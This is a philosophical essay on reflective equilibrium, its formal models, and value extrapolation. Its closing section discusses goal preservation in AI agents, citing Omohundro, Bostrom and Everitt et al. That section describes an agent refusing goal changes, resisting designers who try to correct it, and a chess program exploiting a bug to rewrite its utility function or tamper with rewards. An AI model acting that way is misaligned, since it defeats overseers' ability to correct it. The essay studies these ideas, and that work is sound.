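The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), before it had a name. He wanted to know how we can justify our rules of reasoning, since any argument for them would already use some. He answered that we change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. For example, a gambler who has seen red come up five times in a row may infer that black is due, but also accept that a roulette wheel's past results don't affect its next one. If he is unwilling to give up that rule, he has to reject the inference.

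Rawls used a similar approach in ethics. In a 1951 article he looked for principles that would account for the considered judgements of competent judges, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he introduced the term "reflective equilibrium". People make considered judgements when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls was confident that religious intolerance is unjust, but he treated even such convictions as "provisional fixed points", which he might revise after further reflection.

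In a narrow equilibrium, people find principles that fit the judgements they already have, and only smooth out irregularities. In a wide equilibrium, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and their sense of justice may change radically. Ideally they would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels developed the wide version by adding background theories, for example about what persons are or what morality is for. He required these theories to support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgements it already fits. Suppose someone says the unemployed should get generous benefits because they are not to blame for losing their jobs, but she believes they are blameless only because she wants them to get the benefits. Her theory of blame then adds no support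 for her conclusion, but evidence that a banking crisis closed the factories would add some.

### Turning coherence into a score

Critics complained that words like "fit" and "equilibrium" were too vague to test. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answered with a formal model that a computer can run.

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, the negation of each, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict one another less directly. A theory is a consistent set of principles, and any sentence on the list can serve as a principle.

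A score between 0 and 1 measures how good a combination of commitments and theory is. It is a weighted sum of three quantities, with weights that add up to 1:

- **Account** is 1 − (d/n)², where n is the number of sentences on the list, leaving out negations. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to d. Each sentence that the theory implies and the person has no view on adds 0.3.
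- **Systematicity** is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
- **Faithfulness** is 1 − (g/n)², where g is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or denied. New commitments cost nothing.

She first chooses the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and so on. When neither step changes anything, she has reached a fixed point. She is bound to reach one, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations. But the fixed point may not be the best combination, because she never changes her theory and her commitments at the same time. The model's strictest standard, a full equilibrium, requires that the combination have the best possible score and that the commitments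 be exactly what the theory implies.

### A worked example

Suppose Nora accepts four sentences:

- Merit: how well people do should depend only on their own talent and effort.
- Jobs: employers should ignore who an applicant's parents are.
- Tutors: parents may pay for private tutors.
- Houses: parents may leave their house to their children.

Suppose also that Merit implies Jobs and rules out both Tutors and Houses. Nora's commitments then contradict one another. She weights account at 0.5, systematicity at 0.4 and faithfulness at 0.1.

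Nora starts by looking for a theory. Merit alone has a systematicity of 1, because it is a single principle. It contradicts two of her four commitments, so account is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. She hasn't given up any commitments yet, so faithfulness is 1, and the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.875. The closest rival takes Jobs, Tutors and Houses as three separate principles. It contradicts only Merit, which raises account to 0.9375, but systematicity falls to 0.75 and the score to 0.869, so she chooses Merit.

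Next she reconsiders her commitments. If she keeps both Tutors and Houses, the score stays at 0.875. If she denies one of them, it rises to 0.9625, and if she denies both, to 0.975. So she denies both. Merit is still the best theory, and she has reached a fixed point.

Suppose she cares more about staying close to her original views, and gives faithfulness a weight of 0.4 and systematicity 0.1. The three separate principles then score 0.944 and Merit only 0.875, so she chooses the three. Her theory now contradicts her commitment to Merit. Denying Merit raises the score to 0.95, so she gives up that principle and keeps her judgements about the tutors and the houses.

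| Final position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score if faithfulness has weight 0.1 | Score if faithfulness has weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts Merit and Jobs, denies Tutors and Houses | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.900 |
| Accepts Jobs, Tutors and Houses, denies Merit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.894 | 0.950 |

Since the weights add up to 1, Nora had to take the extra weight from another criterion, and she chose systematicity. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, we can leave systematicity at 0.1, return faithfulness to 0.1 and give account the remaining 0.8. The position that keeps Merit then scores higher again, by 0.975 to 0.969. But Nora would no longer find it, because she chooses her theory first, and the heavy weight on account favours the three separate principles, which fit her original commitments better. She would stop at 0.969, where changing only her theory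 or only her commitments would lower the score.

Nora can't work out the right weights from the arithmetic. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose them. They also point out that the old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative holds only for some weights.

### How much depends on the starting point

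In a test with 500 random starting points and one small set of arguments, Beisbart and colleagues found that 95% of fixed points had the best possible score. When they varied the weights instead, the figure was 88%. So people in the model usually do about as well as their starting point and weights allow, though these figures don't measure whether they agree with one another.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. About half of the 26,000 runs could reach a full equilibrium, and about three-quarters of those could reach only one. The remaining quarter could end in different equilibria from the same starting point, because the program broke ties at random. Among pairs in which each run could reach only one full equilibrium, 27% reached the same one.

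Partial agreement was more common. Only 7% of the paired starting positions were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction, but 31% of the paired final positions were. The increase overstates how much people in the model come to agree, because many of the starting positions contradicted themselves and so were incompatible with everything, while a full equilibrium never contradicts itself. Compared sentence by sentence, the final positions were only slightly more alike than the starting ones.

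Freivogel also tested the charge that "anything goes". He tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but in only 22 different positions. Reflection therefore eliminates most combinations of views. Yet in every set, each sentence was part of some equilibrium, and so was its negation. Someone asking whether parents may hire tutors could therefore reach either answer from a suitable starting point, but couldn't combine it with just any other view.

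*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024), a larger study with 576,000 setups, found more than one best-scoring position in 58% of cases. When faithfulness had less weight, these positions were further from the starting point and from one another. Freivogel and Cacean also tested a version of the model without the squares. According to the report's *Summary*, the best-scoring positions in that version keep every starting commitment whenever faithfulness has more weight than account, even if those commitments contradict one another.

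These models cover only a handful of sentences, and the people in them never talk to each other, so the percentages don't carry over to real debates. But other evidence doesn't suggest that real debates converge more easily. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model and found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a few equilibria, even though every member was guaranteed to reach one. A 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman showed that even professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the order they read them in.

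### Can a prejudice be in equilibrium?

In the model, a prejudice can get a perfect score. A guild master might believe that women should not run workshops, and accept everything that follows from this and nothing else. If he takes this belief as his only principle, he scores 1 on account, systematicity and faithfulness. Whatever weights he gives these three, he has no reason to change anything. The same would be true if he started from the belief that women should be free to run workshops.

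Critics of reflective equilibrium raised this objection long before anyone built the model. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that people's initial beliefs are credible just because they hold them firmly. If those beliefs are fictions, they are still fictions after being made coherent. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out in 2010 that a calm, well-informed person with nothing to gain could judge that morality requires us to kill people at random. This would meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement. A philosopher could exclude it as unreasonable, but only by relying on a standard of reasonableness that she had not reached through reflective equilibrium.

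Defenders usually answer that the objection applies to narrow equilibrium. In a wide one, the guild master also has to consider how well women have run workshops elsewhere, and why men in his position tend to believe what he does. This will help if his prejudice depends on false beliefs about what women can do. If he grants that they would run workshops well and still thinks they shouldn't, the facts don't contradict him. Millgram (2014) notes in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, when describing a proposal by Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji, that it is hard to dislodge a worked-out position with considerations its holder will accept.

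In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared a model of reflective equilibrium with deliberately cautious procedures, such as one that only tidies up a person's starting commitments. The model did better when account and systematicity had a lot of weight. But the comparison measures how far people move, how many contradictions they remove and how simple their principles become, and someone could improve on all three and still end up with a worse prejudice.

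The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives up the claim that reaching equilibrium is enough to justify a view. He thinks we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for an equilibrium and still deny that he is justified in accepting the result. Scanlon says we should find out where that person's reflections diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision at that point. The guild master can also follow this good advice and conclude that he made the better decision. Scanlon's reply means that the method need not endorse every coherent view, but the method still can't settle this dispute.

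Peter Singer, who had criticized the method since 1974, later objected to the judgements it relies on. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer argues that this difference comes from evolution. Our ancestors could kill by pushing but not by throwing a switch, so only pushing triggers a strong emotional response. He thinks that how long a way of killing has existed is morally irrelevant. The philosopher Folke Tersman replies that anyone convinced by this argument can add it to her background theories and discount her judgement about the footbridge.

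Singer finds such replies exasperating, and calls a method that can absorb any objection "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely agrees that wide equilibrium can absorb rival methods, but denies that this makes it empty. On his account, it still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified before reflection starts, or excluding any class of considered judgements.

Singer's own argument also depends on a judgement, that it makes no moral difference how long people have been able to kill in a given way. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to judgements of some kind. Our judgements could still all be unreliable, so this doesn't answer Brandt, but it means critics who defend moral principles of their own have the same problem.

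### Misfit and self-defeat

Nora's views conflicted with each other, and would have done so even if no parent had ever hired a tutor. The two parts of the meritocratic ideal, by contrast, are consistent, and someone who held both could be in perfect narrow equilibrium. The ideal's problem arises only when people live by it, so a critic who just compares judgements with principles will miss it.

She may also miss the office's unstated rule about staying late, because the staff deny having it and would not include it among their starting judgements.

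Reflective equilibrium, however, gives people a wider choice of standards than immanent critique does. Nora could adopt Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off, even if nobody in her society had ever accepted it, as long as it fitted her other views better than Merit did. A critic who started from a principle that the society did not accept would be external rather than immanent. Immanent critics also want to change practices, whereas Nora's reflection changes only her views and leaves inheritance law as it was.

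Nora gave up Tutors and Houses because her remaining views fitted together better without them. She didn't have to find out why she had accepted them. Marx and Jaeggi, by contrast, ask for an explanation of what went wrong.

An explanation would have helped Nora. If she had discovered that she approves of private tutors only because her own parents paid for one, she would have had a reason to give up that judgement rather than her principle, and would not have had to decide by how much weight she gave each. An explanation does not always settle the choice, however. The villagers knew why their harvest feast had failed and could still choose between a granary and private barns.

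### What wide equilibrium can absorb

Someone seeking a wide equilibrium can treat an immanent critic's diagnosis as a background theory. If sociologists show Nora that inherited advantage outweighs talent wherever winners may spend freely on their children, she can no longer accept both parts of the meritocratic ideal. The model allows this because it may include arguments that are valid only given a background theory. The practical contradiction then becomes an ordinary misfit, which she can resolve by changing either part. The diagnosis also meets Daniels's independence requirement, since evidence about incomes and exam results doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of merit.

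Reflective equilibrium can also help where immanent critique is weak. The gang that agreed on fixed shares learned nothing that counted against robbing banks. A person seeking a wide equilibrium can ask how robbery fits with her judgements about the people whose money is stolen.

A critic who uses reflective equilibrium can't also promise, as immanent critics do, to judge a practice only by standards it contains. On Scanlon's account, she may not decide in advance that only certain classes of judgement count. If she is criticising the labour market, she can consider its own norms, but she has to weigh them against everything else she believes, and she can't give them extra weight because they belong to the labour market. Rachel Fraser would probably think this an improvement on immanent critique, since she doubts that belonging to a practice gives a norm any authority.

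The formal model also leaves out the kind of change that most interested Hegel. The doctor who took health to be the absence of complaints had to change her mind about what follows from feeling fine. In the model, the sentences and the arguments connecting them stay the same throughout, so she could never have made this discovery. In ordinary reflection, people can revise what they think follows from what, and think of new principles. But the method doesn't tell them how to find a better concept of health, whereas Hegel at least tried to explain where a better one comes from.

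Other discoveries require people to try something. If a society stopped tying belonging to work, people might find new ways to be needed, or they might become as listless as the unemployed of Marienthal. Nora could adjust her principles and judgements for years without learning which would happen. To find out, somebody would have to pay people an unconditional income and see how they live.

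## How value extrapolation works and what it presupposes

Nora could also ask what she would think of an unconditional income if she already knew how people lived with it. Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what someone's values would become under specified ideal conditions of knowledge and reflection. Its defenders think these extrapolated values are a better guide to what Nora should want than her current ones. Some think they determine what is good for her.

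### The ideal adviser

Brandt, who distrusted firmly held moral beliefs, wanted a test that used only facts and logic. In 1979 he proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind. A student may want to be a surgeon because she has pictured the grateful patients but not the nights on call. If the desire fades once she pictures both, it was not rational. Nobody may praise or scold her during the process, since that would bring in other people's values.

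But a fully informed person doesn't always want what the rest of us need. As crazy88 and a co-author point out in a post on the forum LessWrong, someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but a version of him who knew everything wouldn't bother. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by asking what the informed version would advise. For a person A, he imagines A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Roughly, something is good for A when A+ would want himself to want it if he were in A's place.

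In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and knows how much Lonnie will dislike clear fluids, but would still want him to drink them. Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that Lonnie-Plus's advice only reflects those facts.

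In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. By valuing a thing he means wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving doesn't value the drug. The ideal conditions are those in which we imagine the thing as fully as possible. Lewis treats the choice of conditions and who "we" are as questions his definition raises.

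### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to everyone at once. He asked what goal to give an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world, and he didn't trust its programmers, himself included, to write down the right moral principles. He proposed that the AI start by working out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

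Yudkowsky explains these conditions with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a Fred who knew more would ask for B. Thinking faster covers whatever Fred would work out with more time or greater intelligence. Fred also decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but really because he hates him. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred really wants. He adds the condition about growing up together because people form their values among other people, and he doesn't want to extrapolate the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell.

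People might still disagree under these conditions, and Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and clear their preferences are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, self-contradictory one held by 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than steering everyone towards one particular future. He also gives less weight to wishes that are hard to predict or that people today couldn't understand, especially as reasons to act rather than reasons not to. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it.

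Later in the same essay he demoted these rules to optional additions. He had noticed that a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise over removing it. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the task as overlaying the reflective equilibria that humanity might reach and looking for what has the most coherent support among them.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses "value extrapolation" differently, to mean extending a goal to situations its definition doesn't cover. If a man made a will in 1985 leaving "all my letters" to a niece and died in 2015, his executor has to decide whether that includes emails. The executor doesn't have to ask whether the man would have left them to someone else after further reflection, which is the kind of question that interests Railton and Yudkowsky.

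### Two orders of reflection

All these proposals have the same structure:

V* = P(V)

V stands for a person's present values, P for the idealizing procedure and V* for the values P produces. P includes the information she receives, the abilities she gains and the order in which she acquires them. On Lewis's definition, V* determines what is valuable, so nothing could show that V* was mistaken. crazy88 and a co-author think Yudkowsky needs only reasonably accurate evidence of what people value, so his version of P could contain some errors.

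Suppose Ines has to decide whether to stay near her ailing father or spend three years on a research ship. She gives closeness and independence 50 points each. The procedure gives her a vivid account of a life of each kind. If she still gives the kind of life an account describes at least 50 points, the account moves 20 points to it from the other kind. If she gives it fewer than 50, she fully understands the account but doesn't find it appealing, and her points stay the same.

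| Points for closeness / independence | At the start | After one account | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hears about closeness first | 50 / 50 | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |
| She hears about independence first | 50 / 50 | 30 / 70 | 30 / 70 |

She ends up with the same information either way, but she stays in one case and sails in the other. The numbers are artificial, but most of us know someone who was won over by a book at twenty and could never take its rival seriously afterwards.

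Railton noticed the problem. He argues that we can often tell how one new belief would change a person's desires, and that a series of such changes might take us to A+, provided their order doesn't affect the result, a condition he calls a big "if".

### Can anyone be that well informed?

A defender could reply that if the second life doesn't move Ines, she hasn't fully appreciated it. But then the procedure has to restore her original outlook before she hears about that life. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel considers a thorough version of this, in which the adviser lives one possible life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser may misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser mad.

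Sobel has two further objections. A person's outlook changes over time, so Ines at thirty and Ines at sixty have different advisers, who may contradict each other. An adviser used to perfection might also see Ines's ordinary life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

To deal with conflicting advisers, crazy88 and the co-author borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Its members would be versions of Ines, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. None has to live several lives, so none needs amnesia. This could be a sensible way to reach a decision, but if the two Ineses in the table have one vote each, they are as evenly divided as she was at the start. They might agree on a single year at sea, but Ines could have thought of that compromise without a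 parliament.

Yudkowsky answered the other objections in a comment on the post. People usually feel a loss at least twice as strongly as an equal gain, which makes their preferences inconsistent. An adviser without this inconsistency would not see an ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with its own. Yudkowsky also denied that the adviser should adopt the outlook of every life it considers. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He wants the adviser to judge the experience by his current values.

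This seems right about heroin. But if Ines has never cared for the sea, the same rule might lead her adviser to ignore what she would come to love there. Someone has to decide which changes of outlook count as learning and which as damage.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people may not care what their advisers want. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how this feels to the friends, her adviser has to empathize with them. If she lacks empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than a chocolate-lover's wishes move someone who hates chocolate. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the goals by which we judge a life should not be completely alien to the person living it.

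Rosati also doubts that a single adviser could compare a life of sympathy with a life of obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could be both sorts would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference between the two lives.

Norlin points out that these arguments apply only to an adviser that knows everything, not to one that knows just what the person herself is capable of knowing. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis that replies to Rosati, counts a person's ideals among her present motives. If the tactless friend wishes she noticed more, she already has a reason to listen to an adviser with empathy. Both replies make the adviser more like the person, but that leaves it less to correct. If she is content to be tactless, it may not advise her to change.

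Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's theory fails however we explain the ideal self's choice. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If we can't tell whether his ideal self would want him to go, Zhuang thinks the theory rests on what David thinks is good for David, which is circular. If we infer the answer from his present love of music, his good depends on his state of mind, although Railton wanted it to be an independent fact. And if only his ideal self would love music, that gives the actual David no reason to go.

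The charge of circularity is weak here, because there can be a fact about what would help David even if nobody knows it, as there was about Lonnie's fluids. Railton can also partly answer the last point, because A+ advises A as he is. If David has no feeling for music and couldn't acquire one, A+ would have little reason to advise him to go to a festival. But if he could acquire one, A+ has to judge whether that would be good for him, and it is unclear which facts about the present David would settle this.

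### Who chooses the procedure

In a 2021 essay, "On the limits of idealized values", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This imagined self shows him its ideal world, which is full of tiny mirrored machines computing something he can't understand. It says that what they compute is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and a bit like abstract jazz. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and the imagined self says choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He asks how he could tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong. He raises the same question about a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists.

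Fraser reports the Hegelian charge that contractualism is circular, because we can't choose the right conditions without already knowing the right principles. The same charge seems to apply to P. Whether an altruist's procedure should include the novel depends on whether her altruism is worth keeping, which she was supposed to use P to find out.

The charge fails where P only corrects mistakes about means, because a person's present goals are enough to justify those corrections. Fred wants the diamond, so we can justify telling him where it is without deciding what he ought to value. The same is true of Lonnie, who wants to feel better. Carlsmith suspects that idealization owes much of its appeal to such cases. But P also has to specify whether people should reflect calmly or while they are angry, and how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Even Brandt's procedure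 has to present its facts in some order. More facts don't settle these choices, so the charge has force here.

It still doesn't follow that we need to know all the right values before we can choose a procedure. We know enough to rule out a blow to the head as a procedure, even if it would leave a person with perfectly consistent values. We could use the values we are surest of to choose P, and then use P to correct the others. This isn't viciously circular if P can also lead us to reconsider the values we started from. But several procedures may remain, and Ines can't work out which account to hear first from anything she is sure of.

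We could also choose P by a person's present values, asking which kind of reflection she trusts. This ends the circle because we take her values as they are. Carlsmith objects that she may be torn about that too, and that her opinions about reflection would become the only ones she could never be wrong about. The guild master who thinks women should not run workshops may also think that a sensible man doesn't discuss the matter with women. If we choose P by his present values, he may never hear women's views on it.

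To say that he wouldn't choose this procedure if he reflected properly, we would need another procedure to define "properly". It isn't enough for a procedure to produce people who approve of it, since a fanatic may be grateful to the people who brainwashed him. The Ines who heard about closeness first can say that she learned from it how lonely the ship would be, while the other can say that she learned from the ship how much of her sense of duty was fear.

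Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can start from nothing. In his proposal, programmers would write a satisfactory first procedure, which would work out what procedure people would prefer and could then replace itself with that one. He admits that different first procedures might lead to different endpoints, each optimal by its own criterion, and says he doesn't mind so long as we end up in a "Nice Place to Live".

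Somebody then has to judge whether the place is nice. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would review the predicted outcome and approve or stop it. He hesitates because Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000, including interracial marriage, and he questions whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. A judge who relies on present values may block the improvements that extrapolation was supposed to find, while one who relies on extrapolated values is not an independent check on the extrapolation.

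Carlsmith suggests tolerating some of this uncertainty. Hardly any of the selves he might become would want to torture cats, so torturing them would be a mistake for him under any plausible procedure. Where his possible selves disagree, he treats them as advisers and thinks he has to decide which to listen to. This is a reasonable way to use extrapolation, but it means V* can't settle what he should want when he most needs an answer.

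### Predicting a failure and living through one

Extrapolation can reveal a mistake before anyone suffers from it. Lonnie doesn't have to drink the milk, and villagers who knew enough about droughts could have built a granary before the famine. Immanent critics also make predictions, as Marx did, but they usually can't show that a standard should change until a failure has at least begun.

Extrapolation can also give grounds for criticizing a practice that never leads to a crisis. Yudkowsky expects that people will come to see some ordinary practice of ours as we see slavery. A slave-owning society might be stable and meet every standard that its free members accept, so an immanent critic would find little to criticize. An extrapolator could still ask what the owners would want if they knew vividly what it is like to be owned, though some of them might be unmoved.

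In principle, an extrapolator could learn everything people learn from a real failure, since full information includes what would happen if they went on as they are, but in practice someone has to decide which information is relevant. If the doctor who thought health was the absence of complaints had designed a procedure for improving that idea, she would probably have asked for fuller reports of how patients feel. She had no reason to ask about blood pressure until her patient's death forced her to look for something she had not thought to include.

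A real failure can count against the test as well. If V* is by definition what is valuable, no result can show that P was badly chosen. The villagers could treat their hunger as a reason against the harvest feast because the custom did not define what counted as hunger. Railton's theory allows some learning of this kind. As Zhuang explains it, Lonnie might happen to drink clear fluids, feel better and gradually come to want them when he is ill. Experience then corrects his wants without an adviser, but his good is still defined by what A+ would want for him.

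People who have lived through a failure can usually explain why they gave up their old standard, but Carlsmith's galaxy-sized adviser can't explain its values to him. Yudkowsky sees the danger of acting on values people can't recognize as their own, and advises anyone trying to help a friend not to extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.

But order still matters when people wait for real failures. A village that goes through a famine may learn to store grain. If raiders had come first and taken its stores, it might have learned to keep nothing worth stealing. The villagers can't relive the disasters in the other order, but someone extrapolating Ines's values could try both orders and tell her that her answer depended on which account she heard first.

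## Whether an agent can revise a final goal by that goal alone

Ines was willing to hear accounts that might change what she valued. An agent that judges every option by its present final goals would usually refuse to hear them, because it is less likely to achieve those goals if it no longer has them. Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to keep its present final goals for this reason.

### Scoring a change of goal by the present goal

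Suppose a machine runs a library's repair workshop, and its one final goal is to keep as many books as possible readable. It repairs 1,000 books a year and expects to work for another ten years. An engineer offers to replace this goal with a love of gardens, and the machine predicts that it would then plant fifty gardens and never repair another book.

| Option | Books repaired | Gardens planted | Score by the present goal | Score by the new goal |
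|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Accept the new goal | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The machine has to decide now, while it doesn't value gardens, so it turns the offer down. If the engineer made the change anyway, the machine would then be just as unwilling to change back. Fraser rejected this kind of reasoning as a justification for her rule against matching socks, and it doesn't justify the machine's goal either. But here the reasoning only has to predict what the machine will do.

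The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). In one example, an arsonist alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. This future would be terrible by the agent's present preferences, so Omohundro expects such agents to go to great lengths to protect their preferences. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom called this tendency "goal-content integrity" and listed it among the aims that are useful for almost any final goal.

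Both allowed for exceptions. Suppose a donor who loves gardens offers to pay other people to repair 12,000 books if the machine accepts the new goal. Accepting scores 12,000 by its present goal and refusing scores 10,000, so the machine accepts. Bostrom mentions a similar bargain, in which agents change their goals to make themselves more trustworthy partners. In such cases the agent adopts a new goal without having found anything wrong with the old one.

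### Three chess players and a bug

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model and looked for cases where the argument fails. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will have from the next step on. A utility function scores what happens, here between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies them by a factor γ < 1 for each step it has to wait. A constant score of r therefore adds up to r/(1 − γ).

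Their example is a chess program that types its moves and is rewarded for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To see what it will do, let γ be 0.9. Suppose the program now averages 0.5 per step, but would average only 0.1 by its original goal after the replacement, when every move would have the same utility.

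| Type of agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | Whether it expects the change to affect its play | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have at the time | No | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic program changes its goal because doing so gives it the highest possible value, 10. The ignorant program assumes that it will go on playing as it does now even if it changes its goal, so it is indifferent between changing and keeping it, and may ruin its play by accident. The realistic program expects that using the bug to change its goal would yield 0.5 for the present step and 0.1 for every later one, a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so it does not use the bug.

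Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent which starts out choosing optimally will keep acting optimally by its original goal, whatever changes it makes to itself. If a change would lead the agent, after some possible observation, to act worse by that goal, the agent can foresee this. It therefore rates the change below staying as it is and doesn't make it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assuming that agents modify themselves only when they expect a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way.

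The theorem still allows some changes. The chess program could rewrite its goal in a form that runs faster and leads to equally good moves. It could also tamper with the chessboard program to receive rewards for games it hasn't won, since this changes what it observes but not its utility function.

The theorem also does not cover agents who care about their own goals as well as about what happens, such as someone who wants to become more compassionate. The proof assumes that a utility function scores events in the world, regardless of which utility function the agent has. The model also assumes that agents know exactly what each modification would do to them, which few people know about their own decisions.

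The hedonistic agent does change its final goal, but it resembles Marcuse's clerk, whose idea of freedom shrank until it fitted his life. Its new goal matches the world perfectly because any outcome would satisfy it. Everitt and colleagues also see a drawback in the realistic agent's steadiness. If its designers gave it the wrong goal and want to correct it, it will resist them for the same reason it ignores the bug.

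### The timing problem

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to keep their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom and Omohundro rely only on means-rationality because they want their argument to hold for any final goal.

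In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. This refusal isn't irrational, because she no longer has the goal. They argue that her decision on Monday wasn't irrational either, because she didn't fail to achieve any goal she had at the time or neglect the means to one.

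In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic responds using Marian, another of the paper's characters. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, even though she hasn't failed yet, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one. Similarly, someone who wants to catch the morning ferry and deliberately leaves his alarm off is irrational the night before.

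Other critics say that the argument fits only agents that don't look ahead. Suppose a paperclip maker cares only about the next batch. If two actions would each produce ten clips, but one would also change its goal from paperclips to cakes, it has no reason to prefer either. If it counted all the clips it would ever make, it would avoid the action that changes its goal. Southan replies that the argument concerns only what means-rationality forbids, and that it neither depends on any particular utility function nor predicts what agents will do.

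The critics are right about Marian as they describe her, since she still wants the wall blue when she doesn't press the button. But she could stop wanting it at that moment, and then she would no longer be neglecting the means to anything she wants. Southan and his co-authors are right that means-rationality doesn't forbid this. One might answer that she is irrational over the two days taken together. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that people can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, like someone who always has a good reason to start writing her book tomorrow. But that person still wants to write her book, whereas Marian would no longer want the wall blue.

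A single agent is in one respect a better target for immanent critique than a society, because nobody doubts that demands for coherence apply to it. If the book machine lets damp into its own storeroom, a critic can point out that it is defeating itself. But it could become coherent again either by drying the room or by no longer caring about books. Coherence left Fraser's sock-wearer the same choice.

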